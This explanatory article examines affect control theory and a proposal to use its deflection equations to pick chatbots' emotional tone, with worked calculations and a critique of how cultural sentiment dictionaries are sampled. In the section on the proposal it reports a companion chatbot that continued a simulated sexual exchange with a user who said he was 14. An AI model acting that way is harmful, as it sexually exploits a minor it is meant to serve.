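# Affect control theory as a guide to chatbots' emotional replies across cultures

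## What affect control theory says and why it was proposed for chatbots

Affect control theory is a mathematical theory of how people behave toward one another. The American sociologist David Heise (1937–2021) developed it from the 1960s and 1970s onward. Its central assumption is that people try to keep events in line with the feelings their culture attaches to social roles and actions. Sociologists mostly apply the theory to encounters between people. A smaller group of researchers has proposed applying it to machines that talk with people, most recently to chatbots, where it would help decide which emotional tone a reply may take.

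When a user tells a chatbot that their boss humiliated them in front of colleagues, the reply has to take some tone, whatever advice it gives. It could be soothing, indignant on the user's behalf, brisk and practical, or reserved. The right tone probably depends on what the user takes the chatbot to be, since people want something different from a friend than from an office tool. It may also depend on how much deference people in the user's culture think a boss deserves, and on whether they expect a listener to share strong feelings or calm them. Affective norms are shared expectations about which feelings, or which emotional tone, suit a given role and situation.

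Language models, the AI systems behind current chatbots, may not follow such norms equally well for every culture. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), a benchmark built on emotional responses that differ between cultures, reports that the models lean toward high-arousal emotions, under-predict low-arousal ones, and have particular trouble with the quieter emotional nuances of Japanese. The benchmark tests which emotions models predict, so it is only indirect evidence about the tone of their replies. Still, a model that misjudges what a user is likely to feel is at a disadvantage when replying.

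### How the theory describes an encounter

Heise built on a finding from the psychology of language. In the 1950s Charles Osgood and colleagues found that three dimensions could represent people's reactions to a very wide range of concepts: evaluation (good or bad), potency (powerful or weak) and activity (lively or quiet). Osgood called this "affective meaning", to distinguish it from dictionary meaning. A dictionary defines a father by his part in producing a child. Robinson, Smith-Lovin and Wisecup's handbook chapter *Affect Control Theory* describes a father's affective meaning as quite good, very powerful and somewhat lively. A concept's EPA profile gives a number for each dimension, by convention between -4.3 and +4.3. Three numbers can't capture every difference in meaning. "Winner" and "hero" have similar profiles, although people become winners by beating others and heroes by rescuing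 them.

A sentiment is the stable feeling that a culture attaches to a concept before any particular event, recorded as such a profile. Robinson and colleagues hold that middle-class Americans basically agree about fathers in the abstract, even though people differ widely in what they feel about their own. "Employee" is closer to neutral on all three dimensions. The chapter treats the dimensions as universal, because Osgood's group found them in many national cultures, but treats a concept's position on them as specific to each culture. This is a large part of the theory's appeal for anyone designing a chatbot for users in many countries, because researchers can use the same scale to record, mostly through surveys, what each population feels about bosses or about being comforted.

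People in an encounter see themselves and each other as having identities, which are roles or categories such as "student", "friend" or "assistant". The theory analyzes events, in which an actor does something to a recipient. In one of Robinson and colleagues' examples, which resembles the user's complaint, a boss browbeats an employee at an office party. An onlooker now feels differently about this boss and this employee, and perhaps about the party and even about what it means to browbeat someone. The onlooker's feelings about bosses in general do not change. The temporary feelings that an event produces are called impressions, and they have their own EPA profiles. Heise adapted techniques from Harry Gollob's studies of impression formation to estimate how the sentiments people bring to an event combine to form these impressions.

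Deflection is the squared distance between sentiments and impressions, summed over the actor, the act and the recipient. A low score means that the event was close to what the culture leads people to expect. With American sentiments, "employee corrects boss" produces a deflection of 2.0, a slight disturbance, while "nurse abandons patient" produces 19.0. *Social action as the control of affect* (Heise, 1977), an early statement of the theory, described social behaviour and passing feelings as a control system in which sentiments are the reference signals. A thermostat works in the same way, comparing a room's temperature with a setting and acting on the difference. Heise took the control-system idea from William Powers's work on perception.

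People can reduce deflection by acting. After the correction, the employee might admire the boss, or the boss might instruct or reassure the employee, and the relation between them looks normal again. In the nurse's case, no act in the dictionary of rated behaviours repairs the deflection, so people reinterpret what happened. They may decide that the nurse is really a malcontent, or was accommodating a patient who wished to be left alone. The same mathematics can model what Robinson and colleagues call our tendency to "blame the victim". An observer could make sense of the humiliation in the opening example by seeing the boss as a bully, or by deciding that the employee had earned it. Either reading might lower the deflection, but a chatbot's tone towards the user would differ greatly depending on which one it followed.

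In affect control theory, emotions signal how an event has made a person seem, compared with the identity that person holds. A novice may feel elated when an expert compliments them, because the compliment raises them above how people usually see novices. This difference is a deflection even though it feels pleasant, so deflection is not a measure of distress. According to Robinson and colleagues, the novice may still act to bring the expert's view back down, since deflection moves people to act and emotion only signals how things stand. A reply with low deflection is therefore not necessarily the one that makes a user feel best.

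*The Theory*, the research programme's own summary, divides affect control theory into three parts: a way of measuring sentiments, a set of equations for people's reactions to events, and a mathematical statement of the control process by which people preserve those sentiments. Researchers estimate the sentiments and the equations from the answers of particular groups of people, but the control principle is an assumption about what motivates people. It is also where a description of behaviour can become a standard for it. According to *Overview*, a plain-language account from the same programme, people want the "does" of human behaviour to match the "should" as they see it. That "should" is whatever a population has come to expect. Social scientists can use the theory without deciding whether those expectations are good, but a chatbot designer who adopts it as a rule for replies has to decide.

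### The proposal for chatbots

Researchers suggested giving machines this kind of social sense long before chatbots could converse on almost any subject. In *Affect Control Theory as a Foundation for Socially Intelligent Systems*, a paper for a 2004 symposium, Troyer discussed how the theory might inform research on human-computer interaction. Heise's *Enculturating agents with expressive role behavior* (2004) appeared the same year in a book about artificial agents in a multicultural world. A few research groups have since built working prototypes.

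Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius (2026) make the fullest recent case for the theory in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, a viewpoint article in *JMIR AI*. They recommend four sociological theories to people who study or build chatbots. Affect control theory is the one they apply to the chatbot's own words, as a "normative framework" for alignment, the effort to make an AI system behave in accordance with human values. The article is a proposal, without a system or experiment of its own.

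Affect control theory was proposed for chatbots because they produce insensitive or unexpected replies, and developers cannot foresee all of these in testing. A preprint under the same title (Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius, 2025) had put more weight on another problem, which was that in some tests language models recognised and responded to emotions better than chance but worse than other language-processing tools. By 2026 the emphasis had moved from recognising the user's feelings to keeping the chatbot's replies within social norms. These aims differ because a chatbot might recognise that the humiliated employee is ashamed and still reply in a way that most people would find out of place.

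Campos-Castillo and colleagues propose a response selector. A language model would first generate several candidate replies. The selector would then use the theory's equations to compute a deflection score for each, given the identities of user and chatbot, and avoid any reply whose score crosses a threshold. They write that alignment here means aligning "with low deflection scores". The selector would complement the usual fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a model toward replies that people prefer. The threshold comes from earlier work by sm shuster and Campos-Castillo on social movements, which used deflection scores to judge when a situation is so widely seen as wrong that it can start a movement.

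The theory's equations can be solved for the behaviour that would produce the least deflection, but a filter of this kind only rules out replies that exceed a threshold. For the humiliated employee, a sympathetic reply, a practical one and a slightly formal one might all pass, and the language model would then choose among them. The article also suggests training chatbots on the equations to work out what is appropriate, which would come closer to specifying a tone, but it describes the filter in more detail.

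They argue that developers could choose a reference point suited to a given group of users, since sentiments differ between cultures, subcultures and periods, and could update it as feelings change, since researchers have workable ways of measuring sentiments. They add that because the equations are public, outsiders could see why the system rejected a reply, which is seldom possible with a language model alone. The cultural claim is the most relevant to the user with the humiliating boss, but the article makes it only in general terms. All its worked illustrations concern differences between roles, and none compares the same complaint in two cultures.

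The main illustration concerns sexual role-play. If a chatbot and its user present themselves as girlfriend and boyfriend, the authors expect a simulated sexual encounter to score low on deflection. If the chatbot knows that the user is a minor, the event is instead between "girlfriend" and "child", and they expect a higher score. They give no computed figures for either event. The example is based on the case of Sewell Setzer III, a user of the companion service Character.AI. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, his chatbot continued a simulated sexual encounter after he had told it that he was 14.

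The example supports the proposal less than it seems to. The two versions could contain the same words and differ only in the user's label. As long as the system labels the user "boyfriend", the equations rate the exchange as acceptable. The protection therefore depends on some other component that notices the stated age, replaces "boyfriend" with "child" and keeps the new label for the rest of the conversation. Once a developer has that component, a flat prohibition would give the same protection without any equations. The authors grant that the verdict "may seem obvious" but answer that developers nevertheless lacked suitable safeguards. A general score might be more useful in cases for which nobody has thought to write a rule, but in those cases nobody knows in advance whether the score is right.

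The article also applies deflection to reminders that a chatbot is not a person, which governments have begun to call for to limit emotional dependence. Michigan State University (2026) reported on a separate commentary by Campos-Castillo and Laestadius about the importance of finding the best way to deliver these reminders. In the theory's terms, "girlfriend" and "AI" clash, so an abrupt reminder during a romantic exchange could produce high deflection, which people feel compelled to reduce, sometimes by harmful means. The article therefore suggests moving gradually from girlfriend to friend, then to personal assistant, then to AI. It offers this as a plausible explanation and a subject for future work. The article notes that Setzer, who died by suicide, seems to have already known he was talking to an AI. A single death also cannot show that a change of identity caused the distress or that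 a slower change would have prevented it.

The article ends by applying all its theories to a hypothetical chatbot for people at risk of suicide who lack a sense of belonging. One theory is used to identify groups with few other sources of companionship, another to justify safeguards against dependence on the chatbot, and a third to justify referrals to services that deal with problems such as homelessness or domestic violence. Affect control theory is used only to track deflection, so that the chatbot avoids inappropriate remarks and does not remind users insensitively of what it is. This division is sensible, and it shows that the chatbot's aims, keeping a person safe and connecting them to other people, come from outside affect control theory.

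The article cites *Advancing Affective Intelligence in Virtual Agents Using Affect Control Theory* (Lithoxoidou, Eleftherakis and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that the approach already works, crediting it with the finding that replies informed by the theory are more situationally appropriate than ChatGPT's. The study did find a large difference over 1,480 counselling questions, but it measured deflection, and no human judges rated the replies. It showed that a system instructed to follow the theory's predictions came closer to them. This is a useful engineering check, but it doesn't establish whether anyone would prefer the answers.

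Campos-Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that someone must decide whose reference point counts as "suitable", and that the theory "cannot solve this dilemma". They also note that much of the data comes from college samples, so researchers would need better estimates for other populations, including minors and minoritized groups. This weakens their leading example, which is meant to protect a minor. They want users, policymakers and developers to deliberate together over how to apply the theory. In the preprint, they also left open whether to use widely shared sentiments, which would favour society's rules, or sentiments fitted to the individual, which would favour the user's own preferences.

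The theory therefore leaves several questions open about how a chatbot should reply to the user whose boss humiliated them. The equations yield an EPA profile, and it is unclear how much of a reply its three numbers can determine. The norms would come from one group's ratings of "boss", "employee" and "chatbot", and the user may not belong to that group. It is also unclear whether confirming those norms would help the user. With American sentiments, the behaviour toward a boss that best confirms how people feel about bosses and employees is closest to "agree with", "obey" and "speak to". Those behaviours may match what people expect on an ordinary day at work, but they would be strange advice for someone who has just been humiliated there.

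## How the equations predict a reply and an emotion

A fixed calculation predicts that an employee will "agree with", "obey" or "speak to" a boss, and anyone with the published numbers can repeat it. The steps are the same for a chatbot, with the chatbot as the actor, the user as the recipient and the reply as the act.

### From sentiments to impressions

The calculation starts from a sentiment dictionary, a table of average EPA profiles from surveys. "Employee corrects boss" requires three entries, for the actor, the act and the recipient, with three numbers each. The impression-change equations turn these nine numbers into nine new ones, which measure how good, powerful and lively the employee, the correcting and the boss seem after the event.

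Each equation is a weighted sum whose terms are starting numbers or products of two or three of them. Asghar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Emotionally Aligned Responses in Neural Dialogue Systems using Affect Control Theory*, write the whole set of equations as a matrix of coefficients multiplied by a list of these terms. If an encounter is already under way, the participants start with the impressions that the previous event left, but the sentiments remain the standard of comparison.

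The coefficients come from people's ratings. *Empirically Investigating Determinants of Normative Processes*, an undated manuscript on method by Heise, describes the largest study of this kind, which Lynn Smith-Lovin published in 1987. Undergraduates in North Carolina rated 515 one-sentence events, such as an athlete entertaining a teammate. They rated the people and acts both on their own and within the events, and regression showed how well the isolated ratings predict the ratings in context. Each equation has 64 possible terms, including the constant. Heise's reanalysis of the data found 55 significant predictors across the nine equations for women and 57 for men. Even some of the shared predictors had different weights for women and men, so Interact, Heise's program for running the calculations, has a separate set of equations for each.

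Robinson and colleagues give the equation for how good the actor seems. Its two largest coefficients are 0.468, for how good the actor's identity is in general, and 0.425, for how good the act is. The coefficient for the recipient's goodness is only 0.055, so a better recipient makes the actor seem slightly better.

The recipient matters more through a product, the goodness of the act multiplied by the goodness of the recipient. Kindness to a good person multiplies two positive numbers, which further improves the actor's image. Cruelty to an evil person multiplies two negative numbers, so the product is also positive and offsets part of the harm that cruelty does to the actor's image. If the signs differ, the product is negative, so an actor seems worse for hurting someone good and gains less from being kind to someone bad. Researchers call this product the balance term, after the psychologist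 Fritz Heider's balance theory. They had to discover it from data, and Heise reports that it is half as strong in Germany and has no effect among Canadians.

Another term is the product of the act's goodness and the recipient's power, with a small negative coefficient. Kindness to the weak therefore looks better than kindness to the powerful, which can look like flattery.

In *Predicting Affective Impressions in Human-Computer Interaction*, Shank, Hammond and Sajjad (2025) report that American adults rated "a chatbot" close to neutral, at 0.09 for evaluation, -0.07 for potency and 0.74 for activity, and "a virtual assistant" at 1.80, 1.60 and 0.99. Suppose each helps a person. "Helps" has the profile (3.43, 2.56, 1.62) and "a person" has (0.92, 0.59, 0.43). The act and the recipient are the same in both events, so subtracting one prediction from the other cancels every term that doesn't involve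 the actor, which leaves fifteen terms in the equation for how good the actor seems.

| Term | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness of actor | 0.468 × 1.71 | 0.80 |
| Goodness of actor × goodness of act | 0.048 × 1.71 × 3.43 | 0.28 |
| Goodness of actor × goodness of act × goodness of recipient | 0.026 × 1.71 × 3.43 × 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Power of actor × power of act | 0.027 × 1.67 × 2.56 | 0.12 |
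| Goodness of actor × power of act | -0.038 × 1.71 × 2.56 | -0.17 |
| Remaining ten terms | | 0.12 |
| Virtual assistant's lead over chatbot | | 1.29 |

After giving the same help, the virtual assistant should seem about 1.3 points better than the chatbot. On these scales, one point separates "slightly" good from "quite" good. The example combines recent ratings with coefficients from students in 1978, so the second decimal place means little. The gap is still striking because both names could describe the same software, and a developer can change the prediction by more than a point just by entering one name instead of the other.

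### From impressions to the next act

Deflection adds up how far the event has moved all nine numbers. With A for the actor, B for the behaviour and O for the recipient (the "object" of the behaviour), and with a prime for each impression, the formula is:

D = (A′e − Ae)² + (A′p − Ap)² + (A′a − Aa)² + (B′e − Be)² + (B′p − Bp)² + (B′a − Ba)² + (O′e − Oe)² + (O′p − Op)² + (O′a − Oa)²

If the totals were spread evenly over the nine terms, the 2.0 for "employee corrects boss" would put each impression just under half a point from its sentiment, and the 19.0 for "nurse abandons patient" would put each about a point and a half away. Because the differences are squared, one large difference counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. The version of the formula in *Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) gives every term a weight, which researchers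 usually set to 1. By default, a change in how lively the reply seems counts as much as an equal change in how good the user seems, though a designer might well want to weight them differently.

Finding the act that fits best means running the calculation backwards, with the actor and recipient fixed and the act's three ratings as unknowns. No term in the equations multiplies two ratings of the same element, such as the goodness and the power of the act, so each impression is a linear function of the three unknowns. Deflection is a sum of squares, so it is a quadratic function of them, and its graph is shaped like a bowl. Setting its partial derivatives to zero gives three linear equations, and their solution is the profile with the least deflection.

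Robinson and colleagues report that, before anything has gone wrong, the solution for an employee's act toward a boss is (1.84, 0.03, 0.74), which is pleasant, neither powerful nor weak, and a little lively. After the employee corrects the boss, the employee's best next act is (1.96, -0.37, 0.86), and the closest word is "admire". The employee has to be slightly nicer than usual and noticeably meeker to make up for the correction. If the boss acts next instead, the solution is (1.46, 1.34, -0.49), a calm act that takes back some authority and corresponds to "instruct", "reassure" or "counsel".

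Interact finds those words in a final step, by searching the dictionary for the acts with the closest profiles. "Agree with", "obey" and "speak to" have similar profiles, but a chatbot that obeys its user is very different from one that merely speaks to them. In *Using Interact*, a guide for students, Heise (2002) warns that the program may propose that one person "buries" another. Interact screens out many such mistakes by checking whether a word suits the social institution, such as business, medicine or the family. In one of the guide's examples, the predicted acts of a man towards a woman include "dazzle", "astonish" and "exalt", which Heise calls "perhaps a bit exuberant".

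### The same user and three kinds of chatbot

The best reply to the user whose boss humiliated them depends on whether the developer has given the chatbot the role of an assistant, a friend or a counsellor. Published examples with similar roles suggest how the predictions would differ.

A counsellor resembles a tutor, whom Americans see as good, fairly powerful and slightly quiet. In an example from Asghar and colleagues, a tutor compromises with a student, and the student's best response is to "confer with" the tutor. The tutor's best act is then "counsel", at (2.0, 1.5, -0.5). An assistant that users see as a subordinate would be closer to the employee, whose best act towards a boss is about as pleasant as "counsel" but livelier and with almost no power. The counsellor would offer the humiliated user calm guidance, while the assistant would agree and do as it was told.

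A friend and the user are equals. The nearest published case is probably an informal meeting in Heise's guide between two people labelled only "woman" and "man". The woman's predicted acts include "speak to", "compliment" and "amuse". If people in the user's culture rate friends as warmer or livelier than the woman in this example, the reply would probably be warmer or livelier too.

However, the developer's idea of a role may not match the ratings. A developer who casts a chatbot as an assistant may have a deferential helper in mind, but the American ratings of "a virtual assistant" are slightly higher in power than those of a tutor. The main difference is that the assistant is livelier. These profiles suggest that the equations might make the assistant guide the user rather than obey, although the two profiles come from different surveys.

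These calculations also leave out the humiliation, because it happened in another event, in which the boss was the actor. The chatbot's event contains only the chatbot, its reply and the user. A developer could carry over the impression of the employee created by the boss's behaviour. Alternatively, the developer could add a mood to the user's identity by entering "humiliated employee" instead of "employee", as when "father" becomes "angry father" in the theory. Without either change, the equations will give the same tone for this message as for a request to reformat a spreadsheet.

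### How an emotion follows from an identity

The theory derives emotions from a separate set of equations. In 1987 Christine Averett and Heise estimated how people combine a modifier with an identity, so that the profiles of "angry" and "professor" predict the profile of "angry professor". Solving these equations for the modifier gives the emotion that would turn the person's known identity into the known impression of them after the event.

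Robinson and colleagues simplify the result to a rule: the pleasantness of an emotion is roughly twice the goodness of the impression, minus the goodness of the identity. People feel good when an event makes them look good, and better still when it makes them look better than they expected given their identity. If someone's identity has a goodness of 1.5 and an event leaves them at 0.5, the emotion is mildly unpleasant, at -0.5, even though the person still seems fairly good. Someone with an identity at -0.5 who ends at the same 0.5 has a pleasant emotion, at 1.5. The power of the emotion follows a similar rule, but the impression is multiplied by one and a half instead of two.

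When an event confirms an identity perfectly, the difference disappears and the emotion is as pleasant as the identity is good. The equations predict that a minister in that position feels generous, compassionate and kind. With sinners, the predicted feelings change to ones such as "apprehensive", "overwhelmed" or "lovesick". "Lovesick" is probably another word with a suitable profile but an unsuitable meaning.

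These equations could estimate what a chatbot's user feels and suggest which emotion the chatbot should display. People judge others by such displays. In vignette experiments published in 1999, Robinson and Smith-Lovin found that actors who did something kind without seeming happy about it damaged their own image. Those actors were human, and users may not expect the same show of feeling from software.

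### Changing the label instead of the behaviour

The equations can also be solved for a new identity while the act is held fixed. A person who would be expected to correct a boss has the profile (-1.5, 0.0, 0.37), and the nearest identity in a dictionary of American undergraduates' ratings is "tease". If everyone knows that the person is an employee, that identity is kept and the equations are solved for a trait to add, which gives "contemptuous employee".

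Robinson and colleagues also use the example of the nurse who abandons a patient to solve for the recipient, the sort of person a nurse could properly abandon. The answer is (-1.59, 1.96, 5.85), and its activity value of 5.85 is beyond the end of the scale at 4.3. The arithmetic always produces a profile, even if nobody fits it. Nobody fits this one, although "outlaw", "gangster" and "mobster" come closest.

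Heise expected some students to call the prediction that people blame victims a mistake because blaming victims is unjust. He replied that the program is right, since people do think less of victims. That is a good defence of a theory that describes behaviour, but a chatbot that used the equations to interpret its user would reproduce the injustice because they model this habit accurately.

### How well the predictions match people's ratings

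In Heise's analysis of the 515 events, the nine equations explained between 61 and 84 percent of the variance in average ratings after an event. That is a close fit for such short descriptions. However, Heise calculated this fit on the same events used to estimate the coefficients, and averages are easier to predict than one person's reaction.

The study also has little data on weak or quiet behaviour, which matters for chatbots. Only 8 percent of its verbs had negative potency and 9 percent negative activity, and none was more than slightly weak or slightly quiet. Heise attributes this to the language of social behaviour, which has few such verbs. A reply that soothes or simply listens would often be weak or quiet in this sense, so the equations are based on less evidence for gentle replies than for forceful ones.

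Studies with fewer events miss many of the effects. When Heise repeated the analysis on 128 events, the explained variance fell only slightly, to between 58 and 81 percent, but about half of the significant effects disappeared. Most other studies of this kind, including those behind several countries' equations, used between 100 and 214 events.

Other researchers have tested the predictions about emotion and behaviour. Robinson and colleagues describe a study by Heise and Cassandra Calhan, in which students imagined themselves in 128 situations, such as flattering a professor, and reported how they would feel. The reported emotions were usually close to the predicted ones and seldom far off. In a laboratory experiment by Robinson and Smith-Lovin, students with high or low social self-esteem read a passage aloud and received a favourable evaluation from one supposed rater and an unfavourable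 one from another. Praise made both groups feel good, but the students with low self-esteem preferred to keep working with the rater who had criticised them, as the theory predicts for people who want their view of themselves confirmed.

In another test, Smith-Lovin and William Douglass compared two congregations in the United States, one Unitarian and one belonging to a denomination founded to serve gay people. They measured each group's sentiments about religious and gay identities and used them to generate events. Seven members of the gay congregation then judged the events based on their own group's sentiments to be more likely than those based on the Unitarians'. This suggests that the equations can reflect differences between groups, although seven judges are very few. According to Hoey and colleagues, deflection has also helped to explain what mock leaders said in a simulated business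 game and how people took turns in small groups.

### Shank's test with technology

All of that evidence concerns people. Shank and colleagues tested whether the same equations predict impressions of technology. They asked 151 American adults to rate 128 technologies and kept the best known. They then paired each technology with the human identity whose profile was most similar, for example a spam bot with a womanizer. This let them compare how accurately the equations predicted impressions of machines and of people with nearly the same starting ratings.

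In the main comparison, 405 participants read sentences in which a technology or its human counterpart helps, fails, pleases or disappoints a person, and rated the actor. After the researchers dropped one ambiguous term, 55 pairs remained. Two further studies used a wider range of acts, with the technology as recipient as well as actor. One covered conversational systems, including chatbots, virtual assistants and Siri, with 15 acts such as "listens to", "obeys" and "taunts". The other covered machines that move, such as drones and self-driving cars. A prediction counted as accurate if it fell within one point of the average rating.

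| Whom participants rated | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People as actors | 86.4% | 60.9% | 87.3% |
| Matched technologies as actors | 66.4% | 55.9% | 77.2% |
| Conversational systems as actors | 67.5% | 67.5% | 66.7% |
| Conversational systems as recipients | 64.2% | 95.0% | 56.7% |
| Moving machines as actors | 81.3% | 88.5% | 72.9% |
| Moving machines as recipients | 58.3% | 71.9% | 52.1% |

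Shank and colleagues conclude that the predictions are accurate two-thirds to three-quarters of the time for technology, slightly less often than for people. This is encouraging, since the equations were not designed for machines. The largest gap in the main comparison was in evaluation, the dimension that most directly concerns whether a reply seems kind. Accuracy there was 20 percentage points lower for technologies than for people.

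The researchers acknowledge that the one-point limit was arbitrary. With a two-point limit, accuracy for technologies in the main comparison rises above 90 percent, and with a half-point limit it drops to about 35 percent. Accuracy can also be high because impressions barely changed. The researchers suspect this explains the 95 percent for the potency of conversational systems, since talking to a machine rarely makes it seem stronger or weaker.

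A response selector would need more precision than these figures indicate. The act that suits an employee on an ordinary day and the one that suits them after correcting the boss differ by at most 0.4 points on any dimension, well inside the margin that counted as accurate. The profiles for the employee's "admire" and the boss's "instruct" differ by 1.7 points in potency, so the equations could more plausibly distinguish broad roles than small differences in tone. Deflection also depends on all three dimensions at once. If their errors were independent, all three predictions for a conversational system as actor would be accurate to within a point in only about 30 percent of events.

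Participants also rated single sentences about machines rather than talking to one. Those in the main comparison had an average age of 27, and four-fifths were women. The study left out ChatGPT and similar systems. Shank and colleagues think the equations might work better for these systems because they seem more human. They also note that the test covers only how impressions form. The theory holds that people try to reduce deflection when they deal with one another, but whether they do so with machines has yet to be shown.

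### A tone without content

Even a perfectly accurate prediction would be a profile of three numbers, which describes how a reply should feel but not what it should tell the user. Asghar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a polite request for tea and a blunt order to make some, which have the same purpose but very different tones. Two replies with the same tone can also give opposite advice.

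The system that Lithoxoidou and colleagues built leaves much for the language model to do. In their example, the user's message corresponds to a broken-heart emoji, which the system converts into a profile and then into the word "grasp". Interact calculates that the best response to "grasp" has the profile (3.61, 3.25, 3.34) and labels it "cheer". ChatGPT then has to write the reply, but the label doesn't include what happened to the user, and trying to cheer up someone with a broken heart may go badly if the reply ignores the cause.

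Suppose the calculated action toward the employee is "reassure". The chatbot could explain that the law gives them a remedy against the boss, or say that the boss will have forgotten the whole thing by Monday. Both replies could be equally warm, firm and calm, and so have the same deflection, even if one is false.

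## How the cultural sentiments are measured and who is counted

To calculate a reply to the humiliated employee, a developer needs profiles for "employee", "boss" and "chatbot". Each number in those profiles is an average of ratings, often from only a few dozen people, and the equations use it to represent the feeling of a whole culture. This is reasonable if the raters belong to that culture and largely agree with one another.

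### From a word to three numbers

A respondent sees a word or short phrase and marks a position on a line between two sets of opposed adjectives. *Surveying Cultures* (Heise, 2010) lists the adjectives used in a large 1978 survey in North Carolina. The evaluation scale ran from "bad, awful" to "good, nice", potency from "little, powerless" to "big, powerful", and activity from "slow, old, quiet" to "fast, young, noisy". Respondents ticked one of nine positions on paper. In later surveys, respondents moved a pointer on a screen, and the program recorded the distance.

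Each set of adjectives combines several qualities. "Old" and "quiet" are at the same end of the activity scale, so someone who pictures a counsellor as young and quiet has to compromise. Translation changes which qualities are grouped together. In one Chinese version, the low end of the activity scale was "quiet, slow, and old". A later version combined "calm and sober" with "depressed and gloomy", so a respondent who values a calm listener may find it hard to record that.

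The list of concepts goes back largely to 1975, when Heise examined every entry in a 906-page American dictionary. He found about 1,200 verbs for what one person can do to another and kept 600, dropping rare acts and words that are unclear out of context. From thousands of words for kinds of people he chose 650, many of them from courtrooms, hospitals, families, classrooms, football and the underworld. Later teams in the United States, Canada, Northern Ireland and Germany took much of their vocabulary from this list or its successors. Heise's list left out verbs of more than one word, including some that English speakers often use for comforting each other, such as "cheer up" and "calm down". Later lists included a few verbs of this kind, such as "wait on" and "boss around".

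Each person rates only part of a dictionary. Heise and Clare Francis began a survey of 1,500 concepts at Indiana University in 2002. Rating them all would have taken one person seven to ten hours, so they divided the list into 15 sets of 100 and gave each student one set, which typically took 27 minutes. The average ratings of each concept became its dictionary entry.

### Why a few dozen raters might be enough

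Heise distinguished surveys of cultural sentiments from opinion polls, which need large, representative samples because they measure how people differ. If everyone in a culture has learned the same norm, one person's answer predicts the next person's, and asking more people mostly repeats it. He built on Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), who argued that the pool of cultural information is so large that people have to divide and share it. By Heise's account, their mathematics showed that as few as half a dozen expert informants can give a very clear picture of some shared norms. On this view, researchers should choose people for how well they know the culture, and look for them in the places where its members maintain it.

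Heise's model of a single rating shows what the averaging is meant to do:

R = pW + U + E

A person's rating of a concept (R) is the culture's norm (W) multiplied by how fully the person has absorbed the culture (p), plus the person's own feeling from experience (U) and any slip (E), such as a clumsy movement of the mouse. Over many people, U and E should cancel out, leaving the norm multiplied by the average p. Uncertain raters therefore make strong norms look weaker than they are. If the norm is 3, and half of the raters have absorbed it fully (p = 1) while the other half are unsure (p = 0.5), the average rating is 2.25.

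In this model, a personal difference counts as error even if the person would give the same rating every time. Heise points out that an ideal question would have zero reliability in the usual sense. Reliability in that sense measures consistent differences between people, and ideal informants about a norm would all give the same rating.

Averaging cancels out personal feelings only if the respondents share a culture, understand the concept and have personal feelings that are unrelated to one another's. If many raters have had bad bosses, for example, their personal feelings about bosses will pull the average in the same direction. Heise acknowledges that such shared influences can bias the result. However, he assumes that personal feelings about each concept sum to zero across everyone, with any common tendency counted as part of the norm. This makes the norm equal to the average by definition,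 so averaging alone cannot show that a population has two norms or no norm.

The estimate of p has a related weakness, which is that someone thoroughly at home in a minority culture may look like a poor informant. Heise obtains the estimate by comparing a person's ratings with the averages of all respondents, and he considers it legitimate to drop or give less weight to people who know the culture poorly. His answer is to survey cultures separately. To learn about the culture of Black community life in the United States, he writes, a researcher would go to the homes, churches and leisure venues where people reproduce it. That works for a sociologist who has chosen a group to study, but a chatbot usually has one dictionary for users from many groups.

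### Whose ratings the dictionaries contain

actdata's *EPA dictionary data*, the guide to a software package that collects 40 public dictionaries, shows how much their samples vary. Some general-purpose examples are below, with details from actdata and Heise.

| Dictionary | Collected | Raters | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | mostly 1977–1978 | 1,225 undergraduates | 2,106 |
| Indiana | 2002–2004 | 1,113 students | 1,500 |
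| Germany | 2007 | 1,905 volunteers, over half in their twenties | 1,100 |
| US combined, 2015 | 2012–2014 | 1,743 people, 91% of them students | 2,403 |
| Cairo | 2012–2014 | 1,716 residents | 998 |
| Calcutta | 2013 | 40 native speakers of Bengali | 1,469 |

The Indiana raters included 130 students from the University of Connecticut, although actdata describes the public version as the work of 1,027 Indiana students. Of the 1,113 people in Heise's analysis, 86 percent were white, 98 percent had never married and two-thirds came from five states around the Great Lakes. About 2 percent, or roughly 24 people, gave their background as Black or African-American. They were spread over 15 sets of concepts, which works out to one or two Black raters per concept. Their views will hardly affect an average of more than 70 ratings, even if they differ from the majority's.

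The US combined dictionary pools ratings from 1,368 undergraduates at the University of Georgia, 216 students at Duke University and 159 non-students in Durham, North Carolina. actdata recommends this dictionary and a companion survey of 2,615 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to anyone who needs recent US ratings of a wide range of concepts. Both count as recent because nobody has since published a larger general survey of American sentiments. More specialised surveys have used better samples. For example, researchers studying occupations in 2019 and 2020 recruited 2,726 people who roughly matched the national population.

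Collins (2019), in *Not Another Consensus Analysis*, observes that researchers have routinely surveyed white, middle-class Americans because it is convenient and because they assume these people validly report the country's norms. The assumption is somewhat plausible, since students have grown up with the same schools, films and news as other Americans, and most of them can probably say how people in general feel about doctors and thieves. But their instructions are to report their own feelings, so researchers have to infer from these how people in general feel.

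### When the average describes nobody

Suppose half of a population rates a behaviour +2 for evaluation and the other half rates it -2. The average is 0, which represents neither liking nor disliking the behaviour, although nobody in this population feels that way. Surveying 5,000 people instead of 50 only makes the 0 more precise. If an event leaves everyone with an impression of 0 for the behaviour, this term adds nothing to the deflection when it is calculated from the average. Calculated from either group's own rating, it adds 2² = 4, twice the entire deflection of "employee corrects boss".

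An average represents a minority's sentiment less accurately than the majority's. If nine people in ten say +2 and the tenth says -2, the average is 1.6. That is off by 0.4 for the majority and 3.6 for the minority, or 0.16 and 12.96 when the errors are squared. A chatbot that uses this average could do well in a test with typical users and still be badly wrong about one person in ten.

The same uncertainty affects the entry for "a chatbot". The near-neutral evaluation that Shank and colleagues reported could reflect widespread indifference or a split between people who like chatbots and people who distrust them. A friendly, familiar tone might be harmless if most people are indifferent, but irritate many users if opinion is split.

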